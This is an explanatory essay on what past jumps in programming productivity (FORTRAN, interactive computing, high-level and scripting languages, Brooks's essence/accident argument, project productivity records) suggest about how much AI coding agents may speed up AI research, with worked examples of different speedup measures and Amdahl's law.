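# What past jumps in programming productivity predict about AI-accelerated research and development

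## What does it mean for a tool to speed up programming or research?

Programmers have used software to make programming easier since the 1950s. Compilers translated readable text into machine instructions, which programmers had previously written by hand. Interactive computing let them type at a terminal and see a result at once instead of handing in a stack of cards and waiting. Shared libraries gave them ready-made code, and automated tests caught mistakes they would otherwise have had to find themselves. The newest tools are AI systems. AI coding assistants, typical of 2021 to early 2025, suggest or edit code while a person writes it. Coding agents write, run and correct code by themselves over many steps.

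AI companies now use coding agents to build further AI systems, so the old question of how much tools raise programmers' productivity now bears on how fast AI will advance. The argument is that a tool that shortens coding tasks lets programmers produce more, which speeds up AI research because that research is partly programming. Faster research would then yield better AI, including better coding tools, which would speed up research again. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop about automating AI research, begins by quoting a 1964 passage in which I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion".

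Each step of that inference can fail even if the one before it holds, so each needs its own evidence. Timing a coding task can show whether a tool shortens it, but not what people do with the time they save. Counts of code come closer to showing whether programmers produce more. The AI company Anthropic reported that its staff merged (added to the company's shared code) eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. The experiment counts in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) are similarly hard to interpret. The number of experiments per active experimenter at the company reached a record in August 2026 as use of coding agents rose, but the company's computing power had also grown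 considerably, so the agents cannot account for all of the increase. The cycle may also fail to feed itself, as in the "fizzle" that Toner and colleagues describe, where AI does more and more of the research but the improvements do not compound.

### One week, five measures

People use "speedup" for at least five different quantities, which the example of a hypothetical researcher at an AI company can illustrate. She works 40 hours a week. Each of her experiments takes ten hours: three one-hour coding tasks, and seven hours of deciding what to test, watching the run, reading the results and discussing them. After the company gives her a coding agent, each coding task takes 12 minutes of her time, including giving instructions and checking the work.

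| Her week | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments finished | 4 | 5 |
| Hours on everything except code | 28 | 35 |
| Coding tasks for the experiments | 12 (12 hours) | 15 (3 hours) |
| Extra coding tasks, such as a dashboard for her data | 0 | 10 (2 hours) |

*Task speedup* is the time a task takes without the tool divided by the time it takes with it. If a task takes 60 minutes without the tool and 12 minutes with it, the speedup is 5x. A speedup below 1x means the tool slows the work down.

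The *output multiplier* is how many times more work a person produces in a given period, measured in lines of code, merged changes or finished tasks. If a programmer used to complete 12 coding tasks in twelve hours of coding a week, and with a tool she now completes 25 in five hours, her output multiplier is about 2.1x. She works five times as fast, but her output rises by less because she spends fewer hours coding. A colleague who kept coding for twelve hours a week with the same tool would reach 5x.

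*Value uplift* is how many times more useful a person's total work becomes, so measuring it requires judging what the work is worth. Suppose her team thinks the ten extra pieces of code are together worth 0.4 of an experiment. The value of her week's work then rises from 4 units to 5.4, an uplift of 1.35x.

*Researcher uplift* is how many times as much research she gets done, counting coding and everything else in the job. If she completes five experiments instead of four, her researcher uplift is 1.25x. Under Kwa's stricter definition, an uplift of X means that AI is as useful as having researchers do *all* their activities X times faster. Value uplift and researcher uplift are equal for someone whose work has no value except as research. They differ here because her colleagues value the dashboard, which is not research.

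The *AI progress multiplier* is how many times faster AI research as a whole advances with AI help than without it. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines it as the number of weeks a company would need without AI to match one week's progress with it. The forecast counts only algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get the same performance from less computation, and excludes gains from buying more computers. If everyone at the invented company had an uplift of 1.25x and the company bought no new machines, the multiplier would probably be lower than 1.25x, since the extra experiments would have to share the same hardware. It would be about 1.13x on an estimate that Kwa takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which treats progress as a joint product of labour and computing power.

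So a journalist could truthfully report a speedup of either 5x or 1.13x from this company, and the choice would make a large difference to a forecast.

Percentages can also confuse, because some describe time and others describe speed. If a task takes "19% longer" with a tool, it takes 1.19 times as long, so the speed is 1/1.19, or 0.84x. "50% less time" means 2x the speed, while "50% faster" normally means 1.5x. Large time savings are easy to underrate, since 80% less time is 5x the speed and 90% less is 10x. A minus sign can also mislead. METR (2026) reports a "speedup of -18%" for a group of developers whose tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, which is a gain in speed, to 1.22x.

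### Amdahl's law

Most of the distance between 5x and 1.25x in the invented week comes from simple arithmetic. Call the time a job used to take 1, and let p be the share of it that a tool speeds up by a factor of s. That share shrinks to p/s. The rest, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The speedup of the whole job, S, is the old time over the new:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Coding was 30% of the researcher's week and became five times faster, so her overall speedup should have been S = 1 / (0.7 + 0.06), or 1.32x. It was 1.25x because she spent two hours on the extras. Even if the agent wrote her code instantly and for free, the other 70% of her work would remain, limiting her overall speedup to 1/0.7, or 1.43x. Going from a fivefold to an infinite speedup in coding would gain her about 9%.

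The ceiling depends heavily on p, which nobody knows very well for AI research. Kwa uses 50%, roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable, and says he is quite unsure of it. At 50%, the same fivefold tool gives an overall speedup of 1.67x, with a ceiling of 2x.

The rule is named after Gene Amdahl, an IBM engineer. Amdahl (1967) argued that computers with many processors working in parallel would disappoint. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were for housekeeping, moving data around, which seemed to require doing one step after another. He thought designers of a special-purpose machine might halve the housekeeping but could hardly cut it to a third. That limited the machine to five to seven times the ordinary speed, however many processors it had. His paper has no equations, and the formula came later. UMSL's *Moore's Law*, a university teaching page, gives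 the usual form, for a program split among N processors, with the same ceiling of 1/(1 − p).

Amdahl's argument assumes a job of fixed size. In a note to a 2007 reprint of the paper, Justin Rattner of Intel observed that when people give a parallel machine a bigger problem, the part that must run in sequence can become negligible. Researchers may likewise change their mix of work when code becomes quick to write. If they choose experiments that need a great deal of code and little else, the 30% measured before the tool arrived no longer describes how they spend their time. The 1.43x ceiling applies only to the old mix of work.

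### What AI researchers do all day

Toner and colleagues divide the work between two jobs found at most leading AI companies. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas should get computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs, improve efficiency and assemble datasets. In practice, the two jobs overlap.

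*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides the work more finely. It borrows its method from O\*NET, the American catalogue of occupations and their tasks, and lists over sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating the findings. Writing code falls mostly under building. Running includes watching training runs for trouble, keeping large clusters of machines healthy and keeping models available to their users. A tool that writes code may help with some of this, but it is different work. OpenAI describes its research as a loop in which a failure at any step can hold up everything else.

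The loop also needs computing power, because researchers can seldom confirm an idea for improving an AI system just by thinking about it. Someone has to train a model with the change and see whether it does better. Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch a typical month at a large AI company. Most of the computing power goes to one big training run, and the teams share the rest as *experiment compute*, the computing power used to test ideas rather than to train or serve finished models. Each team manages perhaps one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to find bugs. Ideas that survive move up to larger tests and eventually into the big run. Even with unlimited code on demand, a team would still have to wait for its turn and for the run to finish. For that reason Kokotajlo and Lifland, who expect very fast progress, guess that AI able to speed up coding about a hundredfold would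 yield an AI progress multiplier of only about 5. OpenAI also calls computing power a gating factor, and thinks it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

### Trials, selection and substitution

The cleanest way to measure a task speedup is a randomised controlled trial, an experiment in which chance decides which people or tasks get the tool. In METR's trials, software developers listed the tasks they planned to do, METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, and it then compared the times. Random assignment spreads hard and easy tasks about equally between the two groups, so a large difference in average times is probably due to the tool. The result is an estimate for the developers who took part and the tasks they listed.

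That qualification has become important because of selection effects, which are distortions that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. In METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were leaving some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty by hand. The tasks where AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be left out, which makes AI appear less useful than it is. Chatbot usage records have the opposite bias, because people tend to bring a chatbot the tasks it is good at.

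Task substitution is doing different work because a tool has made it quicker, including work that was not worth doing before. The researcher's dashboard is an example. METR (2026) uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for jobs that people take on only because AI has made them quick, and gives an example of how they complicate measuring a speedup. An engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents, which take an hour each, and making code changes, which take five hours each. AI cuts a code change to one hour. The engineer's old mix of work now goes 1.67x faster. The new mix, four documents and four code changes, goes 3x faster, because it would have taken 24 hours without AI. If both kinds of work are needed and neither can fully replace the other, the increase in the value of the day's work is between these two figures, at 2.24x under METR's assumptions.

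In general, the gain in value is at least the speedup on old tasks and at most the speedup on new tasks, provided that people spend their time where it is most valuable and know how much AI helps with each task. For the invented researcher, the gain is between 1.32x and 1.5x. Neither condition is safe to assume, since people misjudge how much AI helps them, and some write code because it has become fun.

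Many published figures are upper bounds on the time AI saves. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long recent changes to OpenAI's Codex software would have taken an engineer working without AI. It treated the estimates as an upper bound because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built differently. Technical workers also reported a larger change in their speed than in the value of their work when METR surveyed 349 of them in early 2026. The median answer was 3x for speed and, depending on the wording, 1.4x to 2x for value.

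### Two ways to read the record

Seventy years of programming tools can serve as a base rate for predicting how much AI will speed up research and development. Some of the observers whom Toner and colleagues describe see AI as a change like the one from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to spreadsheets. On this view, the size of past gains and the share of each that carried over from a single task to the finished project are a good guide to what AI will do. Others see the start of the self-improving cycle that Good had in mind. Earlier tools helped with code and left the rest of the job to people, but AI may take over the rest too, in which case past gains are a poor guide.

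In terms of Amdahl's law, the two sides disagree about p, the share of research that AI can speed up. If p stays at 30%, research as a whole can never go more than 1.43x faster, however fast AI does its part. At 90% the limit is 10x, and at 99% it is 100x. Amdahl's paper offers some support to both sides, since he wrote that bottlenecks remain because they are hard to remove, but also that engineers had so far overcome every one.

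## How much did earlier tools speed up programmers?

In April 1957 IBM released FORTRAN, a programming language with a compiler, for its 704 computer. Until then almost everyone had programmed in machine language, the numeric codes that a computer executes, or in assembly language, which gives each code a short name. John Backus, who led the FORTRAN project, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that programmers spent much of their effort working around defects in their machines. Some computers, for instance, had no built-in arithmetic for numbers with fractions and no easy way to step through a table of data. Backus's papers and one customer's recollections make FORTRAN unusually well documented for a tool of its age.

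FORTRAN removed the clerical part of programming. A programmer could compute a root of a quadratic equation with one statement that looked much like the textbook formula. The compiler worked out the order of operations, arranged the storage and avoided calculating the same term twice. The programmer still had to know which formula to use and what to do with the answer.

### Forty-seven statements

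*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber et al., 1957) describes one job by a programmer who had taken a one-day course and spent some time with the manual. He wrote the program in four hours, using 47 FORTRAN statements, and the compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The first run gave wrong output, but he traced the error to one statement, and fixing it made the program work. He guessed that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown amount of time for debugging.

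The program was about 21 times shorter in FORTRAN than in machine instructions, but the task speedup for coding was only about 6x, counting the three days as eight hours each. Each FORTRAN statement took him about five minutes, while each instruction would have taken him about a minute and a half by hand. A statement does more than an instruction, so it takes more thought to write. And some of the work, such as deciding what to calculate and in what order, takes about as long in any language. If the day on the course counts too, the speedup on this first job falls to about 2x.

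Even the 6x figure is one man's guess about one program. Backus and colleagues warned that a single case is seldom a good measure of a system, particularly when the system's makers choose it. The program also shrank more than most. *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) gives an average of seven machine instructions per statement, excluding ready-made subroutines.

### What the first customers saved

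Better evidence comes from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract. Unlike most computer centres, it kept careful records of programming time and of the computer time used for debugging. According to Backus, its average cost per debugged machine instruction was about a quarter as high with FORTRAN as with assembly language. Programs were about the same length in machine instructions either way, so the cost of programming and debugging a job fell by about three quarters.

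On average, a FORTRAN statement replaced seven instructions and saved three-quarters of their cost, so writing and debugging it cost as much as 1.75 instructions done by hand. Productivity therefore rose fourfold, and treating the sevenfold drop in length as the gain would overstate it by three-quarters.

The records are limited because nobody gave the same job to two groups or chose at random which jobs to write in FORTRAN. The firm may have used it mainly for the jobs that suited it. Backus was also reporting on his own product, with data from his employer's subsidiary. His other figure, that users had often cut elapsed time tenfold, is a poorer measure of labour because elapsed time includes any waiting between steps.

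General Motors used FORTRAN but had no programming tool to sell. In *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, Ryckman told a 1978 conference what the company's research laboratories had found two decades earlier. FORTRAN cut programming and coding effort by a factor of 5 to 10, not counting the time people spent formulating and analysing the problem. The total cost of a typical programming assignment fell only 2.5-fold, because it also included computer time for compiling, recompiling and debugging. A programmer took over the whole machine for each session, rarely for less than 10 or 15 minutes. The 2.5 figure is probably the most useful of the early ones, since it covers a large set of programs and includes the cost of running the tool. But it is a ratio of costs, and Ryckman does not describe how the laboratories matched the programs they compared.

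The savings are smaller still when measured over the whole problem. Backus estimated that programming and debugging in assembly language usually accounted for half to three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem by computer. If FORTRAN cut that part of the cost to a quarter and changed nothing else, Amdahl's law implies that the total cost fell by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3.

Ryckman adds that the comparison soon lost its meaning because people began writing larger and more complex programs. His department had also trained engineers and scientists to write their own programs, and he estimates that the computer's workload grew at least three times as fast as it would have if the in-house programmers had kept working alone in assembly language. This is an early case of task substitution. The growth in workload also doesn't measure how much faster anyone worked, since much of it came from new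 programmers.

The project had promised more than this. *Transcript of Presentation* (Backus, 1978) quotes the group's 1954 plan, which said that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". By 1957 the group's stated aim was to cut both to less than a fifth of what they had been, which is fairly close to what the Service Bureau Corporation reported. The group was worse at predicting its own progress, and for about two years it kept expecting to finish the compiler in six months.

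### Why people adopted it

Owners of the 704 adopted FORTRAN quickly. General Motors was using it for 40% of its computer load within eight months. In April 1958, a year after the release, more than half of 26 surveyed installations used it for most of their problems. By that autumn it was producing over half of the machine instructions for some 66 computers. FORTRAN therefore went from release to majority use in about a year and a half, in a community of about sixty computer centres that did mostly scientific and engineering work.

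That count starts late, however. Laning and Zierler at MIT had a compiler for algebraic formulas running by May 1953, but the establishment, as Backus put it, "completely ignored this system". Counting from 1953, scientific programmers took about five years to adopt compilers of this kind. One likely reason is that the early systems slowed the machine by a factor of five or ten, as Backus recalls. A centre's computer could then cost about as much as its programmers, so a tool that halved the programmers' work but made every program run ten times longer could easily lose money.

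Backus's group therefore put most of its roughly 18 person-years of work into making compiled programs run about as fast as hand-written ones. Backus thought FORTRAN's acceptance would have been in serious danger if its programs had run only half as fast as hand-written ones. Most customers who heard about the plan in 1954 and 1955 did not believe the group could do it, and similar doubts persisted after FORTRAN succeeded. In the early 1960s, developers still wrote almost all operating systems in assembly language because they thought compiled code was too inefficient for them.

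### A fixed number of statements a day

Multics, an operating system that MIT, Bell Laboratories and General Electric built in the 1960s, was an exception. Its programmers wrote most of it in PL/I, a *high-level language* like FORTRAN that hides the computer's individual instructions. Fernando Corbató, who led the MIT side, looked back on five years of this work in *PL/I As a Tool for System Programming* (1969). His lasting observation was that a programmer finishes about the same number of statements in a given time whatever the language.

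If that is right, a better language raises productivity in proportion to the work each statement does. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 operating system, drew this conclusion in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). A PL/I statement in Multics did the work of about three to five words of hand-written machine code, so he estimated that a better language could raise productivity by as much as fivefold. He later argued that gains of this kind are limited.

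Fivefold is a reasonable upper figure, but it rests on a rule of thumb. Corbató's observation compares different people writing different systems, without holding the difficulty of the work constant. The FORTRAN records fit the rule only loosely. If a FORTRAN statement had taken as much work to finish as an assembly instruction, the Service Bureau Corporation's saving would have been sevenfold instead of fourfold.

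A group inside the Multics project gave a lower estimate for its own work. Four experienced programmers built a new PL/I compiler in 18 months, writing it in PL/I and preparing the code at terminals. According to Freiburghouse, in *The Multics PL/1 Compiler*, the same design would have taken twice as long in assembly language with punched cards and batch runs. That 2x covers the high-level language and interactive computing together, and it is again a guess about a project that never took place. Still, it is a reason not to multiply the gains from separate tools, which would have given 10x here (5x for the language and 2x for the terminal).

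### Interactive computing

In the early 1960s, most computer centres ran programs in batches, and programmers waited hours for results. *Time-sharing* systems made interactive computing possible by switching the computer between many users so quickly that each seemed to have it to themselves. Programmers no longer had to wait for results and then remember where they had left off. The systems were expensive, but advocates said the savings in programmers' time more than covered the cost. Critics thought instant access would make programmers lazy and careless.

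Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1966), in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance*, compared online and offline debugging at System Development Corporation, a Californian software company. As far as they knew, they were the first to take controlled measurements of programmers doing standard tasks. Twelve professionals with an average of seven years' experience each wrote two programs, one to interpret algebraic equations that a user typed in and one to find the only path through a 400-cell maze. The researchers randomly split the twelve into two groups of six. One group debugged the algebra program online, at a terminal, and the maze program offline, while the other did the reverse. When working offline, programmers gave written instructions to a member of staff and got their results two hours later. Everyone wrote the first version of the code offline,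 so the experiment compared only debugging.

| Program | Mean hours online | Mean hours offline | Speedup from working online | Mean hours offline without the slowest person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 34.5 | 50.2 | 1.5x | 26 |
| Maze | 4.0 | 12.3 | 3.1x | 9.6 |

The first three columns of figures seem to clearly favor time-sharing, but the last column shows that the algebra result depends on one person, who took 170 hours to debug the program. The online times vary too little to include a figure that high, so this person must have worked offline. The other five in the offline group averaged about 26 hours, which is less than the online average. Dropping the slowest person from only one group is not a fair comparison, but a result that one person can reverse is a poor guide to the size of the effect. The maze result is more reliable, since the online group stays well ahead even when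 the slowest offline person is dropped.

The statistical evidence is also weak. On the raw hours, the online advantage was not *statistically significant*, meaning that chance could too easily have produced a gap that large. After a transformation to reduce the influence of extreme values, it reached the 10% level, where a gap that large would turn up about one time in ten if the tool made no difference. After a further adjustment for each person's coding skill, it reached 2.5%, which meets the usual threshold of 5%. Because the result passed only on the third analysis, it deserves less trust than if it had passed on the first.

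The hours also included the two-hour waits, so four waits would account for the whole gap on the maze. A programmer who could do something else while waiting would have lost much less time than the table suggests. In 1967, Lampson's *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"* objected mainly that the first report of the experiment did not consider what its numbers meant.

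The 1968 journal version by Sackman and colleagues also describes a second experiment, with nine trainees, in which the offline waits usually lasted minutes. The trainees still debugged faster online, by more than the waiting could explain, which suggests that uninterrupted work itself speeds up debugging somewhat. But the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.13, or 0.06 after adjusting for program length). The paper's abstract nevertheless describes faster debugging as statistically significant in both experiments.

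### Differences between people

The experiment became famous for the differences it found between individual programmers. The slowest took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6, a 28-fold difference. Sackman and colleagues thought this more important than anything they had found about time-sharing.

Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, pointed out that the 28:1 ratio compares someone who worked offline with someone who worked online, so part of the difference is due to what the experiment was testing. Within a single group, the largest ratio is 14 to 1. Three of the twelve programmers had written in assembly language instead of the recommended high-level language, and two of those three took the longest of all. Without them, the largest ratio is 9.5 to 1. Tools may therefore explain some of the difference that had been attributed to talent.

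Comparing the best with the worst is a poor measure of how much programmers differ, because the ratio grows as more people take part. Prechelt collected the times that 614 people took on 61 tasks in software engineering experiments, and compared the typical member of the slower half of each group with the typical member of the faster half. The ratio was usually about 2 to 1, although programming tasks varied more than others. He also found that this gap between people was much larger than the typical gap between the two ways of working that an experiment compared.

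This variation is why small trials of programming tools rarely give conclusive results. In Prechelt's data, the standard deviation of the times, a measure of their spread, was typically about half the average. With that much spread, a simple comparison of two separate groups needs roughly 25 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true speedup of 1.5x, or about ten in each for a true speedup of 2x. Fewer people are needed if each person works under both conditions, as in the study by Sackman and colleagues, but their groups had six people each.

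### Later languages and ready-made code

Prechelt later compared languages directly in *An Empirical Comparison of Seven Programming Languages* (2000), which covers 80 programs that all turned telephone numbers into words that are easier to remember. Programs in the scripting languages Perl, Python, Rexx and Tcl, which handle more routine work automatically, were about half as long as those in C, C++ or Java and took about half as long to write. Writing time fell roughly in proportion to program length, as Corbató's rule would predict.

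This study's groups were also recruited differently. The people who used C, C++ and Java were mostly students in a supervised experiment, while the scripting-language users were volunteers who answered an online appeal and reported their own hours. The volunteers may have been keener and more skilled than average, and may have underreported their hours. A gain of about 2x is believable, but we can't tell from this study how much of it came from the languages and how much from the people who chose them.

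Programmers also saved labour by reusing code. A FORTRAN program could call on a library for common functions such as square roots. FORTRAN II, released in 1958, let programmers compile each part of a program separately and add it to the library for others to use. At General Motors, the change also let people attempt larger programs. Ryckman recalls that programs of more than 300 or 400 statements had typically been too expensive to compile and test repeatedly. Afterwards, FORTRAN took over virtually all of the laboratories' application programming.

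The gain from reusing code depends on how much of the job the existing code covers and how long it takes to find and adapt. Suppose library routines could replace 60% of the code in a program, and finding and adapting them took a quarter of the time needed to write that code from scratch. If the job consisted only of writing code, it would go about 1.8x faster. The gain can be far greater where a library covers nearly everything, as some machine-learning libraries do for standard methods, but only for people who want what the library offers.

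In the 1980s, fourth-generation languages let users describe the report or data-entry screen they wanted and left the procedure to the software. Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools helped people draw designs as diagrams, and some generated code from them. Counting lines of code is an especially bad way to judge such tools. A generator can turn a short description into hundreds of lines where a programmer writing by hand might have needed far fewer, so a seller who divides lines produced by hours worked can report almost any gain. The generator also does nothing to shorten the discussions about what the screen should show.

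### The gains side by side

The measured gains mostly fall between 1.5x and 5x, with higher figures only for the narrowest definitions of coding. Some are ratios of hours and others of cost, and most rest on small samples, comparisons of unmatched jobs, or someone's guess about how long the work would have taken without the tool. Only the FORTRAN adoption time comes from a count of users.

| Tool | Date | Kind of evidence | Gain | Years to wide adoption |
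|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRAN, one 47-statement job | 1957 | One programmer's estimate, in a case the makers chose | About 6x on coding time | About 1.5 on the IBM 704, or 5 from the first algebraic compiler |
| FORTRAN, Service Bureau Corporation | 1957–58 | Cost records of an IBM subsidiary, on unmatched jobs | About 4x on the cost of programming and debugging | As above |
| FORTRAN, General Motors | From 1957 | A customer's internal studies, recalled in 1978 | 5x to 10x on coding effort, 2.5x on total programming cost | As above |
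| High-level languages for operating systems | 1960s | Rule of thumb from comparing projects | Up to 5x | Still rare in the early 1960s |
| PL/I and interactive computing together | Late 1960s | A team's estimate for its own compiler | 2x on development time | No figure |
| Interactive computing | Early 1960s | Controlled experiment with 12 professionals | 1.5x and 3.1x on debugging hours, including waits | Many managers still undecided in 1966 |
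| Scripting languages | Mostly late 1980s and early 1990s | 80 programs for one task, without random assignment | About 2x on programming time | No figure |

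## Did whole software projects speed up as much as single tasks did?

The gains of 1.5x to 5x from earlier tools were mostly in writing and debugging code. A software project also involves finding out what the customer needs, designing the system, testing it and fitting it to other systems. Fred Brooks, a former IBM manager, thought this other work had come to take most of the time. His essay *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) is the best-known argument that no single tool will make software dramatically cheaper.

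### Essence and accident

Brooks divided the difficulty of software into two parts, using terms from Aristotle. *Essential difficulty* is the work of deciding exactly what the software must do, including what data it keeps, how its parts relate and what should happen in every case. *Accidental difficulty* is the work of expressing those decisions in code. In a payroll program, working out how overtime affects sick pay is essential, and the work is the same in any programming language. Keeping track of the machine's memory is accidental, and many languages now do it automatically.

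He gave four reasons why the essential part stays hard. Software is unusually complex for its size, because programmers turn any repeated part into a shared routine, leaving only parts that differ. It must conform to arbitrary rules set by other people and institutions. Users keep wanting changes. And no single drawing captures its structure the way a floor plan captures a building's.

He argued that earlier tools had removed accidental difficulty and that each had a natural limit. He credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain, but a language that already offers every concept a programmer thinks in can't raise productivity much further. Interactive computing reaches its limit when the computer responds within about a tenth of a second, because people don't notice further improvements. The largest accidental difficulties were already gone, so he expected smaller gains from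 removing the rest.

From this he predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. But he thought that the many improvements then under way should together bring a tenfold gain.

By Amdahl's law, a tool that eliminated accidental work would make a project 1/(1 − *a*) times faster, where *a* is the share of total effort spent on accidental work. A tenfold gain therefore requires *a* to be at least nine-tenths. The share must be larger for a real tool, which speeds up accidental work without eliminating it. If the tool made that work 20 times faster, *a* would have to be almost 95% for a tenfold gain.

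So the argument depends on how large *a* is, and it assumes that tools don't affect the essential work. Brooks had no measurement of *a*, but he believed in 1986 that conceptual work already took most of the time.

### Brooks's review after nine years

In *"No Silver Bullet" Refined* (1995), Brooks found that his prediction was holding. Several people had written to say they had found a silver bullet, but he was still waiting for an independent user to report a tenfold gain. He now estimated that the accidental part was half or less of the work, but said this was only his opinion.

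Brooks's evidence on productivity was a few impressions from well-known consultants. Capers Jones believed that more disciplined programming methods had tripled productivity between equivalent programs written ten years apart. Ed Yourdon saw people getting fivefold gains from workstations and software tools. Tom DeMarco had not seen any organisation improve tenfold, even with all the new techniques together, and Brooks conceded that his own hopes for the combination looked too optimistic.

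These impressions are hard to reconcile. Suppose a project in 1995 needed one year of essential work and one year of accidental work, in line with Brooks's estimate. If tools had made it five times faster since 1986 by reducing only the accidental work, it would have taken ten years in 1986, with nine spent on accidental work. Brooks believed at the time that the accidental share was far smaller. Perhaps Yourdon's figure was too high or covered only part of the work, or perhaps the tools had reduced some essential work too. No one had refuted Brooks's prediction by the end of its decade, or tested it with good measurements.

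### Problems nobody attempted

Dan Luu, a software engineer, thinks Brooks was wrong to put any limit on the accidental share. His essay *Against essential and accidental complexity* argues that people do not attempt problems that their tools make hopeless. To know how much labour future tools could save, Brooks would have had to include jobs that nobody in 1986 would have considered.

Luu gives the example of a job at work that required downloading a large set of logs (records of a program's activity) and sorting the entries into types. With a modern language and a ready-made library, he wrote the sorting code in a few minutes. He thinks that in 1986 he would have been lucky to write it in an hour, and that the code for downloading the logs would have taken more than ten times as long to write as it does now.

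Luu also queried data on how his company's software used its computers. The query took about a year of processor time but finished in minutes. He calculates that finishing even a year's work for a 1986 personal-computer chip in five minutes would have taken about ten Cray-2 supercomputers, and by one count Cray built only 27.

The supercomputer comparison is a calculation from published speeds. The rest is Luu's own estimate, including his view that essential work was under 1% of the query job. Nobody timed a programmer doing either job with 1986 tools. Since nobody would have run such a query then, the speedup on it is larger than the gain in value.

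His Microsoft example has better figures, which come from *Windows* (Lucovsky, 2000), a talk by an engineer who worked on the operating system. Windows 2000 had 29 million lines of code. Its version control system, which stores code and combines people's changes, could not give each team a separate branch, so everyone's changes went into one shared copy. Staff approved about 100 changes a day by hand, which for 1,400 developers is about one change each every 14 working days. Developers also needed two hours a day to update their own copies. A new system cut this to five minutes, a 24x speedup.

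Luu estimates that better version control, testing and hardware could easily have made development ten times faster, but Lucovsky's figures support only part of that. Even if developers did nothing else during those two hours, cutting them to five minutes would have given them 7.9 useful hours in an eight-hour day instead of 6, a gain of 1.3x. Most of a tenfold gain would have had to come from ending the queue for approval and the stoppages when someone's change broke the system. Lucovsky does not report how much faster changes went through afterwards.

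Luu's more damaging objection is to the line between essential and accidental work. Brooks allowed that buying a ready-made component reduces essential work, because the buyer no longer has to design it. But a programming language can include the same component, so a better language can reduce essential work too. The ceiling of 1/(1 − *a*) is therefore a poor forecast over decades, because both the jobs and the line between the two kinds of work can change in that time.

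### Records of whole projects

Several organisations keep records of finished projects. Many measure output in *function points*, which count what the software does for its users, regardless of programming language.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time*, Premraj, Kitchenham and two co-authors studied 602 Finnish projects from 1978 to 2003. Projects begun by 1994 averaged 0.18 function points per hour and those begun from 1997 averaged 0.23, a gain of about a third. After adjusting for project size, type and industry, the researchers found that productivity rose until the early 1990s, fell until about 1997 and then rose again more slowly.

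The International Software Benchmarking Standards Group (ISBSG), which collects data from companies around the world, found that productivity fell by 66% between 1989 and 2009 across nearly 6,000 projects (*Independent report reveals IT industry productivity is worse now than it was*). Developers delivered ten units of functionality a month in the early 1990s and four by 2008. But Jiang, Naudé and Comstock (2007) found irregular ups and downs in 4,106 projects from the same collection (*The Variation of Software Development Productivity 1995-2005*).

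The consultancy QSM has records of over 10,000 business projects since 1980. Its *Long Term Trends in Software Development* uses an index that combines the amount of new code with the effort and time it took. The index peaked in the 1990s and has been flat since 2000. By contrast, *Software productivity progress during the first decade of the 21st Century* (Reifer, 2017) describes gains between 2000 and 2010 in 1,000 projects.

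These records differ even in the direction of change, probably in part because none is a random sample. Companies choose whether to contribute, and the mix of projects changes over time. In Finland, banking and insurance projects, the least productive kinds, became more common. QSM's projects became smaller, and small projects tend to score lower on its index. The fall ISBSG reports could mean that developers became slower or that companies submitted a different mix of projects.

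Outsiders cannot easily check findings from the Finnish data, because the data are private and researchers cannot publish them in full. *Evidence-based Software Engineering* (Jones, 2020) instead relies on public data and shares the data and code with readers.

Official price indexes can also miss productivity gains. Software should become cheaper as programmers become more productive, but custom software has no standard unit for statisticians to price. If they let its price follow programmers' pay instead, the index does not change when a programmer gets twice as much done for the same pay. Prices of packaged software do not isolate productivity either, because they depend on competition and the number of copies sold as well as the hours it took to write.

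All three project collections also start too late to show whether the large gains from FORTRAN and interactive computing carried over to whole projects. The best evidence on that is still General Motors' experience with FORTRAN, where a 5x to 10x gain in coding cut the total cost of programming by a factor of 2.5. The collections do cover the period of scripting languages, the web and widespread code reuse. The Finnish gain of a third over that period is much smaller than the roughly 2x gain that scripting languages seemed to give on a single task.

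### Where the time went

One reason is that much of the work before and after coding did not speed up as much. Brooks thought the hardest part of a project was deciding precisely what to build, and a faster compiler does not help clients decide that. Clients usually do not know what they want in enough detail, and he thought they could not specify it correctly until they had tried some early versions.

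Coordination and testing also take more time as a system grows. Lucovsky compared the first version of Windows NT, released in 1993, with its successor, Windows 2000.

| | Windows NT 3.1 | Windows 2000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 6 million | 29 million | 4.8x |
| Developers | 200 | 1,400 | 7x |
| Testers | 140 | 1,700 | 12x |
| Faulty changes per developer per year | 2 | 4 | 2x |
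| Time to fix one | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 2x |
| Total time spent fixing them per day | 20 minutes | 10 hours | About 30x |

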